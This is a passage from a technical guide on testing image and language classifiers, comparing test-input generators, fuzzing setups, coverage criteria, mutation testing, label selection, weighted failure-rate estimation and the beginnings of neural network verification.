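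1. Generate an image of a chosen class, such as "5", from a random code, and check that the classifier labels it "5" with enough confidence.
2. Find the labels that the classifier considers next most likely, such as "3".
3. Blend part of a code for "3" into the code for "5", and repeatedly halve the search range to find the smallest blend that changes the answer.
4. Keep the images before and after the change if they are similar enough.

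This method suits a tester who has few labelled images or wants new examples instead of altered copies. The label is at particular risk of being wrong, because a "5" blended with a "3" may have become a "3".

### Simulation

A simulator builds an image from a scene description that includes the type and position of every object, so the labels and bounding boxes come with the image. Testers can also stage events that would be too dangerous on a real road, such as a child running out from behind a van. If the simulation includes the whole car, its steering and braking affect what the camera records next, so testers can find out whether a missed object leads to a collision.

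Simulation is the natural choice for testing claims about driving behaviour and for rare, dangerous scenes. Its main drawback is the time it takes, since each test may need a complete simulated drive. Zohdinasab reduced this time with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts how a drive would turn out, and found it indispensable for producing failures with chosen features. A detector can also respond differently to a simulated pedestrian than to one filmed by a real camera, even when people easily recognise the simulated one. Testers should therefore try to reproduce important failures with real images.

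### Four generators on three datasets

A generator that works well on small images may do badly on large ones. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K (the 1,000-class version of ImageNet). DeepHunter is a coverage-guided fuzzer. DeepFault finds neurons linked to wrong answers and changes images to activate them. AdvGAN trains one network to make image changes that mislead another, and SinVAD searches the latent space of a generative model.

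For each dataset, Mzoughi and colleagues used ten batches of 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of these images for which the generator found at least one failure, and the average time per image.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 2 s | 72.0%, 46 s | 34.0%, 1,080 s |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.2 s | 90.0%, 1 s | 42.6%, 743 s |
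| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 16 s | 83.8%, 25 s | 32.0%, 60 s |
| SinVAD | 89.0%, 58 s | 52.3%, 87 s | 100%, 540 s |

DeepFault came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, SinVAD was the only generator that stopped working: its images were invalid, and some were black. A tester who compared only failure counts would still have chosen it, because it appeared perfect on that measure.

Among the other three, the best choice for ImageNet-1K depends on how much computing time is available. DeepFault found failures for the most images, but AdvGAN was much faster. AdvGAN took about 3 minutes of computing for each image with a failure, compared with about 29 minutes for DeepFault and 53 minutes for DeepHunter. These figures are the time per image divided by the share of images with a failure.

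DeepHunter's failure rate also depends on whether we count original or generated images. It found a failure for 34% of the original ImageNet-1K images, but only 2.27% of the images it generated caused one, because it generates many images from each original.

Mzoughi and colleagues measured variety by how much the size of the changes differed from image to image. SinVAD's changes varied most on the two smaller datasets. On ImageNet-1K, the standard deviation was 4.56 for DeepHunter, 0.3 for DeepFault and 0.1 for AdvGAN. This measure is rough because changes of the same size can produce different failures, and changes of different sizes can expose the same failure.

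Nobody checked whether the images in this comparison had kept their labels, so the failure counts in the table are unverified for all four generators. Mzoughi and colleagues used a similarity score called LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. By this score, SinVAD's ImageNet-1K images were very unlike the originals. But low similarity does not make an image invalid, because a clear, newly generated "5" may also be unlike the "5" it started from. Each dataset also had its own classifier, so the changes in ranking may be partly due to the classifiers rather than the images.

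### Choosing a fuzzing configuration

A tester who uses fuzzing has to choose a coverage score and a rule for picking the next image from the queue. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage scores and three picking rules on four image datasets, which makes 84 configurations, and ran each for 15,000 rounds.

The choice of coverage score greatly affected how long fuzzing took but had little effect on the results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fuzzing took 126 minutes with the fastest score and 9,354 minutes, or six and a half days, with the slowest. The slowest score tracks 1,500 sections of every neuron's range of activity, while the fastest measures only how far an image lies from the average of its class in the model's final layer. Yet when both sets of images were measured on the slowest score, those produced with the fastest score reached 79.83%, compared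 with 75.83% for those produced with the slowest. The choice of score also made little difference when Vekariya and colleagues retrained the models on the failures.

The picking rule determined how many of the starting images led to a failure. With TensorFuzz, an older tool that mostly picks recently changed images, only 7% did. With DeepHunter's rule, which makes an image less likely to be picked the more often it has been changed, the share was 65%. Vekariya and colleagues raised it to 78% by limiting how often the fuzzer could return to descendants of the same starting image. Limits from 50 to 250 gave almost the same result.

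The improvement over DeepHunter was uneven. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the shares were 48.8% and 48.1%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of these images did not lead to new coverage. The limit on rounds may also have contributed, since 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 starting images if each round picks one image.

Vekariya and colleagues advise using a coverage score that takes little compute and spreading the changes over many starting images. This can produce more failures than anyone can inspect, since the study produced about 1.5 million. They deliberately set no limit on how much pixels could change, because it would have excluded realistic fog and changes in lighting. Without that limit, whether the failures are valid depends on how severe the effects are and how many of them build up.

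### Combined perturbations

Real conditions rarely occur one at a time. A camera may have a dirty lens on a foggy evening while the car is moving. Suppose a tester chooses five types of perturbation, each at ten levels, one of which is "none". The number of combinations is:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 per image

Testing 100,000 versions of each of 1,000 photographs takes 100 million runs of the model. The order of the effects can matter too, because blurring a foggy image gives a different picture from adding fog to a blurred one. Five effects can be applied in 120 orders.

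Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, reduce the work by running only the tests with at most two perturbations and predicting the rest. One of their examples has three perturbations, scale, contrast and blur, at six levels each (again including "none"). This gives 216 combinations:

| Perturbations applied | Combinations | What TestifAI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Runs the model |
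| One | 15 | Runs the model |
| Two | 75 | Runs the model |
| Three | 125 | Predicts the accuracy |

A tester can't reliably predict a model's accuracy under combined perturbations by multiplying its accuracies under each one. For accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate perturbations, this method gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, for all three together. It assumes that the perturbations act independently, but they can interact, for example when low contrast makes blur more harmful. Multiplying also counts the model's ordinary errors more than once. If a model is right on 90% of unaltered photographs, its predicted accuracy under two harmless perturbations would be 81%.

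TestifAI instead trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the results of 91 tests. When Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one text task, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, though this figure includes the tests used for training. In a harder check, which used only combinations with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, none of which were used for training, the error in the average accuracy was at most 10.9 points. Combined with a rule that stops a test early once its result has settled, the method reduced the number of model runs by 58% to 83%.

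Five perturbations at ten levels each give 100,000 possible tests, of which 1 + 45 + 810 = 856, or less than 1%, use at most two perturbations. However, Arif and colleagues combined at most four perturbations, so predictions for all five would be a further extrapolation. They recommend running some tests with three perturbations if the tester suspects interactions that pairs do not reveal. The method estimates average accuracy, so it does not identify which photographs fail or the worst combination for each photograph.

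### A human study of five generators

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through an online crowdsourcing service and asked them what they saw in generated images. DeepXplore adds patches and changes brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. SinVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models, while DeepJanus redraws digits as curves.

All the generators started from a single class, "5" for the two digit datasets and "pizza" for ImageNet-1K. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet-1K. The classifier's prediction differed from the starting label for every image, so all the images would have counted as failures if nobody had checked them.

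Two assessors looked at each image and either chose a label or said it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella left out any image if its assessors disagreed about whether it belonged. In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that the assessors recognised as belonging to the task. The second is the share of recognised images that still showed the starting class.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet-1K |
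|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

Sinvad's house numbers show why a tester has to check both whether an image is recognisable and whether it has kept its label. People recognised 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still a "5". Both assessors saw a house number in 67 of the 100 images, and at most about six of these had kept their label. A tester who trusted the starting labels would have reported 100 failures, with good evidence for about six. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the recognisable house numbers kept their label.

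The generators had different weaknesses. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. DeepJanus worked well on handwritten digits, which are easy to describe as curves, but poorly on photographs of house numbers. Sinvad's results on ImageNet-1K depended on its generative model. With the large model that Riccio and Tonella used, people recognised 60% of the images on which they agreed, whereas the simpler model in the Mzoughi comparison produced black images.

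The generators are probably somewhat worse than the study suggests. The two assessors disagreed on about a quarter to a third of each generator's house-number images, and images that people disagree about are hard to label with confidence. The results for ImageNet-1K are based on 20 images or fewer per generator, all starting from the pizza class.

### How well automatic checks agree with people

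Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds images like those it was trained on better than unfamiliar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image does not belong to the task. DAIV sets its threshold for reconstruction error using a second dataset of unsuitable images, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets its threshold to reject only a small, chosen share of ordinary images.

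The checks accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. The agreement figure overstates how well the checks work, because most of the images were recognisable. On ImageNet-1K, for example, both checks accepted every image and still agreed with people in 87% of cases.

What a tester needs to know is how many bad images a check catches. Adding up the published counts gives this result:

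| Images | Rejected by people | Of these, caught by DAIV | Of these, caught by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus house numbers | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| All others | 65 | 10 | 0 |

Even the good result for DeepJanus is misleading, because DAIV and SelfOracle also rejected all 46 of its house-number images that people had recognised. DeepJanus's images were black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both checks accepted all 18 images that people rejected. Of the 75 that people recognised, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60, largely because the backgrounds were no longer perfectly black.

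These checks measure how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether it is recognisable. Neither tests whether the image still matches its label, so a "5" that has turned into a clear "1" will pass.

Arif and colleagues use a different automatic measure, Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares a set of altered images with a set of ordinary ones. TestifAI can predict KID for combined perturbations and exclude combinations with a poor score. For one driving dataset, images looked valid up to a KID of roughly 0.06. But on CIFAR-10, they found recognisable and unrecognisable images with the same score. Testers can therefore use KID to help discard whole combinations of perturbations, but not to determine whether an individual image is valid.

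### The trade between validity and variety

The easiest way to keep test images valid is to change the original photographs very little, but a test set made this way may miss failures that small changes don't cause. Generative models can produce images that differ more from the originals, but they can also change what an image depicts, as happened with Sinvad's house numbers.

Merabishvili and colleagues measured this trade by adjusting a setting called truncation, a form of latent regularisation. It pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

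w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1, the code does not change. If one number in the code is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, setting ψ to 0.6 changes that number to 1.4. Codes near the average tend to produce images that are more typical but also more alike. At ψ = 0, every code would become the average, so the test set could be valid yet contain only copies of one image.

The images first had to pass automatic screening for classifier confidence and similarity. Two people then judged whether they were valid examples of their class. These are the results for MNIST, with variety measured as the average LPIPS difference between valid images:

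| Truncation | Judged valid | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 0.194 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 0.224 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.215 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 0.190 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0.152 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 0.143 |
| Adaptive | 15 of 25 (60%) | 0.252 |

Without truncation, 44% of the images that passed the automatic screening were valid. Setting the truncation parameter ψ to 0.6 raised this to 80% but reduced variety by about a fifth.

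With only 25 images per setting, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 24% to 65% for the first figure and 59% to 93% for the second. The data support the claim that truncation helps on MNIST, but not that 0.6 is better than 0.5. The assessors also knew which class each image was supposed to show and settled disagreements by discussion, which may have affected the scores.

The effect of truncation varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the share of valid images rose from 52% to 68% at ψ = 0.6, again with some loss of variety. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 92% of the images were valid without truncation, so there was little to gain.

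The adaptive setting lowers ψ step by step for each code and stops when the image becomes acceptable. On MNIST, it produced the most varied images, and 60% of them were valid. It needed 161 starting codes, compared with 504 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, it was no better than using no truncation, so a tester cannot rely on it to avoid the trade-off.

The share of test images that must be valid depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate needs valid images that represent the conditions in the claim. A lower share of valid images may be acceptable in an exploratory search if people can review the failures. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining methods by creating new images with a generative model, removing the invalid ones, and then making small pixel changes to the rest.

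### Auditing a generated test set

Before counting failures, an engineer can audit the test set in much the same way as a set of text tests:

1. Record how each image was made, including the original photograph or latent code, the generator and its settings.
2. Group the images by generator, effect and severity, and draw a random sample of failures from each group. Draw some passing images too, because a wrong label can also hide a failure.
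3. Mix in some ordinary images with obvious answers, to check that the reviewers are paying attention.
4. Have at least two people review each image independently, without seeing the expected label or the model's answer. Ask "What does this show?" and offer the task's labels, "cannot tell" and "none of these". For a detector, have them check the boxes as well.
5. Sort the sampled failures into genuine failures, images with a wrong label, images outside the task, and images on which the reviewers disagree. If the reviewers agree on a new label, score the model's answer against it.
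6. Estimate the total number of genuine failures by weighting each group by its size, as for text tests.

Suppose a classifier fails on 1,200 foggy images and 800 images from a generative model. Reviewers check a sample of each and judge 90% of the foggy failures and 40% of the generated ones to be genuine. The estimate is then 1,080 + 320 = 1,400 genuine failures out of 2,000.

If one setting produces mostly invalid images, the engineer should correct it and generate that group again. Any filter must apply to passing images as well as failures, because removing invalid images only from the failures would make the model's failure rate look too low. An automatic check can do the filtering if the engineer first compares its results with the reviewers' answers and reports the share of invalid images it catches and the share of valid images it wrongly rejects.

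The engineer should also count how many original photographs the failures come from. If the 1,080 genuine failures in fog all come from 60 photographs, they may reflect only a few distinct weaknesses.

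## Deciding whether a test set is sufficient

An audit shows which tests are valid, but not whether there are enough of them. For an average-case claim, the sampling bound implies that 3,000 independent passes support a failure rate below about 0.1%. No number of passes is enough to support a worst-case claim, and few test sets are the random samples that the bound requires. Researchers have therefore looked for a coverage criterion, a score for how thoroughly a test set exercises a model or its range of inputs.

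### The analogy with code coverage

In conventional software, code coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during testing. Suppose a braking program has a faulty line that runs only when the road is icy. Tests without ice never run the line, so they cannot expose the fault. Measuring coverage reveals that the line has not been tested, even if nobody knows it is faulty. A test that does run the line may still not expose the fault.

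The test generator DeepXplore brought this idea to neural networks in 2017. It treated neurons as the counterpart of program statements, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation.

The analogy fails because an ordinary network has no neuron that runs only on icy roads. Every input passes through all the neurons, and only the size of the activations differs. Errors do not usually come from single neurons either, because the answer depends on a weighted combination of many activations. That combination can give the wrong label even when each neuron behaves normally.

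A network might fail only when neurons 1 and 2 are both strongly active. If one test activates only neuron 1 and another activates only neuron 2, the two tests cover both neurons without exposing the error. Some criteria count combinations of neurons instead, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A layer of 100 neurons, each either active or inactive, has about 10³⁰ possible states.

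### Four coverage criteria

Suppose a network has three neurons and a tester runs two tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Neuron coverage, the criterion DeepXplore introduced, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Suppose a network has three neurons, and a test set covers two of them, or 67%, at a threshold of 0.5. If the same tests cover all three at 0.25, the tester can reach 100% by lowering the threshold, without adding a test.

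Activation-range coverage uses the lowest and highest activation that each neuron produced on the training data. In the k-multisection version, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and calculates the fraction that the tests reach. If each neuron's range is 0 to 1 and k is 4, tests A and B reach two sections of each neuron, or 6 of the 12 sections across the three neurons (50%). Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. Tests A and B score zero on it, but a test that pushed neuron 3 to 1.2 would count.

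Surprise adequacy measures how far a test's activations, taken together, are from those the training data produced. The tester divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets, and coverage is the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test. With 20 buckets between 0 and 2, tests with surprise values of 0.43 and 0.47 fall into the same bucket and give 5% coverage. Adding a test at 1.2 raises coverage to 10%.

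Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, needs no threshold or buckets. It measures how much activations vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons:

NLC = (1 / m²) × sum over all pairs i, j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive if two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For tests A and B, the nine absolute values add up to 0.5625, so NLC is 0.0625. A network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. The score has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell from 0.0625 alone whether the tests are sufficient.

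### The case for coverage and the early studies against it

A tester can calculate coverage for a million unlabeled photographs. Coverage is a percentage, so it also gives testers a target, and it can guide a fuzzer. Adding almost any new input to a test set can raise its coverage, so early experiments in which adversarial examples raised coverage don't establish that it responds to errors.

Most of the studies that tested the assumption more directly in 2019 and 2020 found little support for it. According to Guo and colleagues, Zenan Li's group found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs. Tests with high coverage found errors largely because their generators were already searching for adversarial examples. Yizhen Dong's group found only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness, and Shenao Yan's group found that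 retraining on inputs that increased coverage did not necessarily make a model more robust. Fabrice Harel-Canada's group questioned whether neuron coverage was a meaningful target, because raising it could make generated inputs less natural.

In 2024, Ming Yan's group found differences between the criteria. Among test sets of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples, but criteria based on individual neurons did not. When the group varied the number of classes instead, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with that number, particularly when there were few classes to begin with, while surprise coverage hardly changed. A high score could therefore mean more errors or more kinds of object, depending on the criterion.

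The evidence also comes mostly from small images. Of the studies in the survey, 64 used MNIST and only 25 used ImageNet.

### The 2026 review of NLC

NLC had seemed the strongest answer to these doubts because it outperformed the older criteria in its original evaluation. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that it lacks properties that any coverage criterion needs.

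Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Adding tests cannot lower code coverage, because the lines that earlier tests ran still count as covered.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores +5 and −5 and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the program adds the larger values. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% on ImageNet.

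The sum over layers also mostly reflects the last layer, which contributed more than 89% of the total in every model they examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately, or at least putting the layers on a common scale before adding them.

Adding up covariances also discards their pattern. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices with the same NLC, although one describes a chain of three related neurons and the other describes two directly linked neurons and an independent third. They suggest using the determinant of the matrix, which is 56 for the chain and 48 for the direct link, but acknowledge that this would not solve the other problems. Another problem is that the determinant is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, as with tests A and B.

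The review also disputes the evidence for NLC. The original evaluation assumed that 10,000 different images must have higher coverage than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim and colleagues compared the average activation patterns of such sets. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images had almost the same average pattern as the full set, while copies of 100 similar images differed from it nearly 200 times as much. Whether the full set should have higher coverage therefore depends on which 100 images the tester picks and how the tester measures diversity. But average patterns can match even when the same 100 scenes keep recurring, so this result does not make noisy copies an adequate substitute for new photographs.

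These objections rule out NLC as a stopping rule, but Kim and colleagues accept that a generator could still use it as a signal to maximise. They consider the original experiment on guiding a generator to be properly designed.

### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this research was on image models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on transformer language models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

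Their experiment separates the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of the set with small changes to letters or words. The changes left the model's answers the same in the noisy version and made them wrong in the erroneous version. They then measured how much each version added to the coverage of the original texts.

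On average, the erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones (one passage of the paper gives 0.28%). In models of Llama's type, for instance, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with noisy texts and 22.1 with erroneous ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to use it to tell whether a set contains them. This may be partly because Ren and colleagues adapted the criteria by averaging each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which could dilute the effect of changing one word.

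Two other results confirm problems with neuron coverage and NLC. The 5,000 original texts already gave BERT 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, so a tester aiming for full coverage would have stopped before trying any difficult texts. Adding erroneous texts lowered BERT's NLC from 0.193 to between 0.176 and 0.185, the kind of fall that Kim and colleagues warn about.

Coverage was better at tracking diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of altered copies made from a small sample of them. Coverage followed the expected order across the three sets in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. In a similar test of class balance, where the most varied set contained two classes instead of one, it followed the expected order in 30 of 33.

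The first result relies on the assumption about altered copies that Kim and colleagues dispute. The second is more reliable but less useful, since a tester with labelled texts can count the classes directly. Coverage might help more with unlabelled texts, although the model's predictions already give a rough count.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps to generate failures. Starting from 1,000 texts, they produced 10,000 altered ones by each of five methods:

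| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three combined | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

Combining the criteria produced 29% more of these texts than random changes did. The gain is useful if producing and running each text takes a lot of computation. But the comparison gave each method the same number of texts, not the same amount of time, and calculating coverage takes time that a tester could spend on more random changes. Changes can also build up in a guided search, as they do in image fuzzing, so some of the additional failures may be invalid tests.

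### Measuring the inputs instead

A tester can also measure the variety of the inputs directly. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of tests, but the result depends on which kind of distance the tester uses. A photograph and a copy shifted sideways may be far apart in pixel values, and two images that look identical to a person, such as a photograph and an adversarial version of it, may be far apart in the model's activations. A varied set can also leave large gaps. Kim and colleagues point out that a set of very different rare cases may contain no ordinary ones.

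Coverage of the intended operating conditions avoids much of this ambiguity, because the tester lists the conditions that matter before collecting any images. For a traffic-sign classifier, the list might be:

- weather: clear, rain or fog
- light: day, dusk or night
- sign: clean, dirty or partly hidden

The three factors can combine in 27 ways. A tester who cannot collect all of them can cover every pair of conditions, such as fog at night or a dirty sign in rain, with nine well-chosen combinations. If the test set has no photographs of partly hidden signs at dusk, everyone can understand the gap and knows how to fill it, whereas testers can't tell from an uncovered neuron which photographs are missing.

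The list of conditions can be incomplete, and a tester cannot tell from the coverage score that a condition such as snow was left out. A covered combination may also contain only one photograph, which is far too few to estimate the failure rate there. The tester still needs enough independent photographs of each combination to support the claim.

One method for building such lists automatically, Input Distribution Coverage, uses a generative model to learn a small number of features from the training images. The tester filters out test images that do not belong to the task, divides each feature's range into sections, and checks which combinations of sections the remaining tests reach. Engineers do not have to choose the features by hand, but a learned feature may not correspond to anything they can name, and the features will not include conditions that are missing from the training data.

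### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test set detects deliberately planted faults. The tester makes altered copies of the model, called mutants, each with a fault such as a wrong training setting or mislabelled training data. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results show that the mutant behaves differently from the original model. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test set kills.

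Kim and colleagues used this method to check another assumption behind NLC. The original evaluation had treated images with adversarial changes that did not alter the model's answer as a weak test set. But out of 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 model, the altered images killed 46 and the ordinary test images killed 44. This gives no sign that the altered images are weaker, though a difference of two mutants does not show that they are better. They may be useful because they lie close to the model's decision boundary, where a small fault can change its answer.

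The mutation score comes closer than neuron coverage to measuring what a tester wants to know. In a 2020 comparison by Jahangirova et al., which the survey cites, it was also more sensitive to the errors in a test set than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. A surviving mutant shows a specific kind of fault that the tests would miss. However, the method takes a lot of computation, because planting a fault in the training data or settings means training a new model for each mutant. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because a test set that detects wrong training settings may still contain no examples of fog.

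### RobOT's loss-based measures

Another approach is to judge each test by how close it comes to the worst case. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures based on the model's loss. One of them, zero-order loss, is the loss on the test. It is hard to compare between images because some images produce a high loss after almost any change.

First-order loss (FOL) estimates how much further the loss could still rise within the permitted bound. For a test x′ made from an original image x, with an L-infinity bound of ε and a loss gradient g at x′:

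FOL = ε × (sum of |gᵢ|) − sum of (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × gᵢ

Suppose an image has two pixel values, ε is 8 and the gradient stays at (0.3, −0.1). At the original image, FOL is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. Raising the first value by 8 reduces FOL to 0.8. Also lowering the second by 8 reduces FOL to zero, because both values have moved as far as ε allows in the direction that increases the loss.

Wang and colleagues used FOL to choose tests for retraining, either by sampling evenly across its range or by combining tests with the highest and lowest values. They also built a fuzzer guided by FOL and compared it with ADAPT, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage. In 20 minutes, ADAPT produced more tests on average over four datasets (17,864 against 13,667), but retraining on its tests raised accuracy on adversarial examples by only 34.2%, against 51.1% for tests from the FOL fuzzer.

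The evaluation used only small image models and measured robustness with only a single-step gradient attack and ten steps of PGD. Wang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models retrained on examples from these attacks were only 9% to 25% accurate on images from three other generators. FOL also depends on informative gradients, so a model with masked gradients can have an FOL near zero even though a different attack would defeat it.

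A low FOL suggests that the gradient-based search around one photograph has nearly converged, but it does not show that the tester has started from enough photographs. To decide when to stop, RobOT also measures accuracy on a separate set of adversarial examples. It repeats testing and retraining until that accuracy reaches a level the user has chosen or the budget runs out.

### Choosing which inputs to label

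A car company may have millions of road photographs but the money to label only a few thousand. If the aim is to find failures, the engineer can start with the photographs on which the model is least certain. A well-known method, DeepGini, scores uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels:

Gini score = 1 − sum of pᵢ²

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 0.58, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.04. The engineer labels the photographs with the highest scores first. The score takes almost no computation, but this method misses photographs on which the model is confidently wrong. It can also pick hundreds of nearly identical photographs of one confusing junction.

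Selecting for diversity avoids labelling many similar images. One method repeatedly adds the image that lies furthest from those already chosen, and another adds the image that increases coverage the most. Both spread the labels over more kinds of input, but some labels go to unusual images that the model handles easily.

Uncertainty has mostly done better than coverage in direct comparisons. According to Guo and colleagues, Weiss's group found in 2022 that DeepGini did better overall than coverage-based methods across running time, failure ranking and retraining. Ma's group found in 2021 that uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification and selected better images for retraining. In a 2024 comparison by Wang et al., however, a version of surprise coverage ranked failures on ordinary inputs better than uncertainty did. The best method probably depends on the model and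 the data, so an engineer should try several on a small labelled sample first.

An engineer can also combine uncertainty and diversity, for example by grouping the photographs by weather and light, then labelling the most uncertain ones in each group. This prevents one difficult junction from using up the budget, and still favours images likely to expose a failure.

### Estimating a failure rate from a selected set

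A set chosen to expose failures contains more of them than ordinary use does, so its failure rate is too high. Suppose a model misclassifies 290 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs, a true rate of 2.9%. The engineer does not know this, but ranks the photographs by uncertainty and labels 500 from each of two groups, chosen at random within the group:

| Group | Photographs | Labelled | Failures found | Each failure stands for |
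|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 2 photographs |
| All others | 9,000 | 500 | 5 | 18 photographs |

The engineer finds 105 failures in 1,000 labelled photographs, or 10.5%, which is more than three times the true rate. The correction is to divide each failure by the probability of selecting that photograph. With N photographs in total and a selection probability of πᵢ for photograph i:

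estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × sum over the failures found of 1/πᵢ

The probability is 500/1,000 in the uncertain group and 500/9,000 in the other. The estimate is therefore (100 × 2 + 5 × 18) / 10,000, or 2.9%.

Each failure in the larger group stands for 18 photographs, so chance can change the estimate noticeably. Finding eight failures there instead of five would raise it to 3.4%. The engineer should report a confidence interval that accounts for the weights.

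The correction works only if every photograph had some chance of selection. If the engineer labels only the 1,000 most uncertain photographs, no weighting can account for failures among the other 9,000. The same problem affects most fuzzing and adversarial search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce a particular image, or how often such an image would occur in use. An engineer who wants to find failures to repair and also report a failure rate should therefore set aside a random sample for the estimate before starting the search.

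## Proving that no failure exists within a stated range

Even a well-guided search leaves almost all the permitted inputs untried. A verifier covers them by calculation, working out limits on what the network can output over the whole perturbation set. For a classifier, the question is whether the correct label always keeps the highest score:

f(x)y − f(x)ᵢ > 0 for every wrong label i and every x in the perturbation set

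Here f(x)ᵢ is the score for label i and y is the correct label. There are three possible answers:

- **Proved.** No input in the set causes an error.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier returns an input in the set that causes one, and anyone can check it by running the network.
- **Undecided.** The verifier ran out of time or memory, or its limits were too loose to settle the matter.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many verifiers begin with an attack such as PGD, because finding a counterexample quickly makes it unnecessary to attempt a proof.

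### Bounding a small network

Many of the networks that verifiers handle use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The output is the distance between a and b, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are too loose to decide the property because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although a cannot exceed b by 1 while b exceeds a by 1.

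Linear bounds keep the connection to the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, this straight line is never below ReLU(z):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2, and adding the lines for the two terms gives:

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

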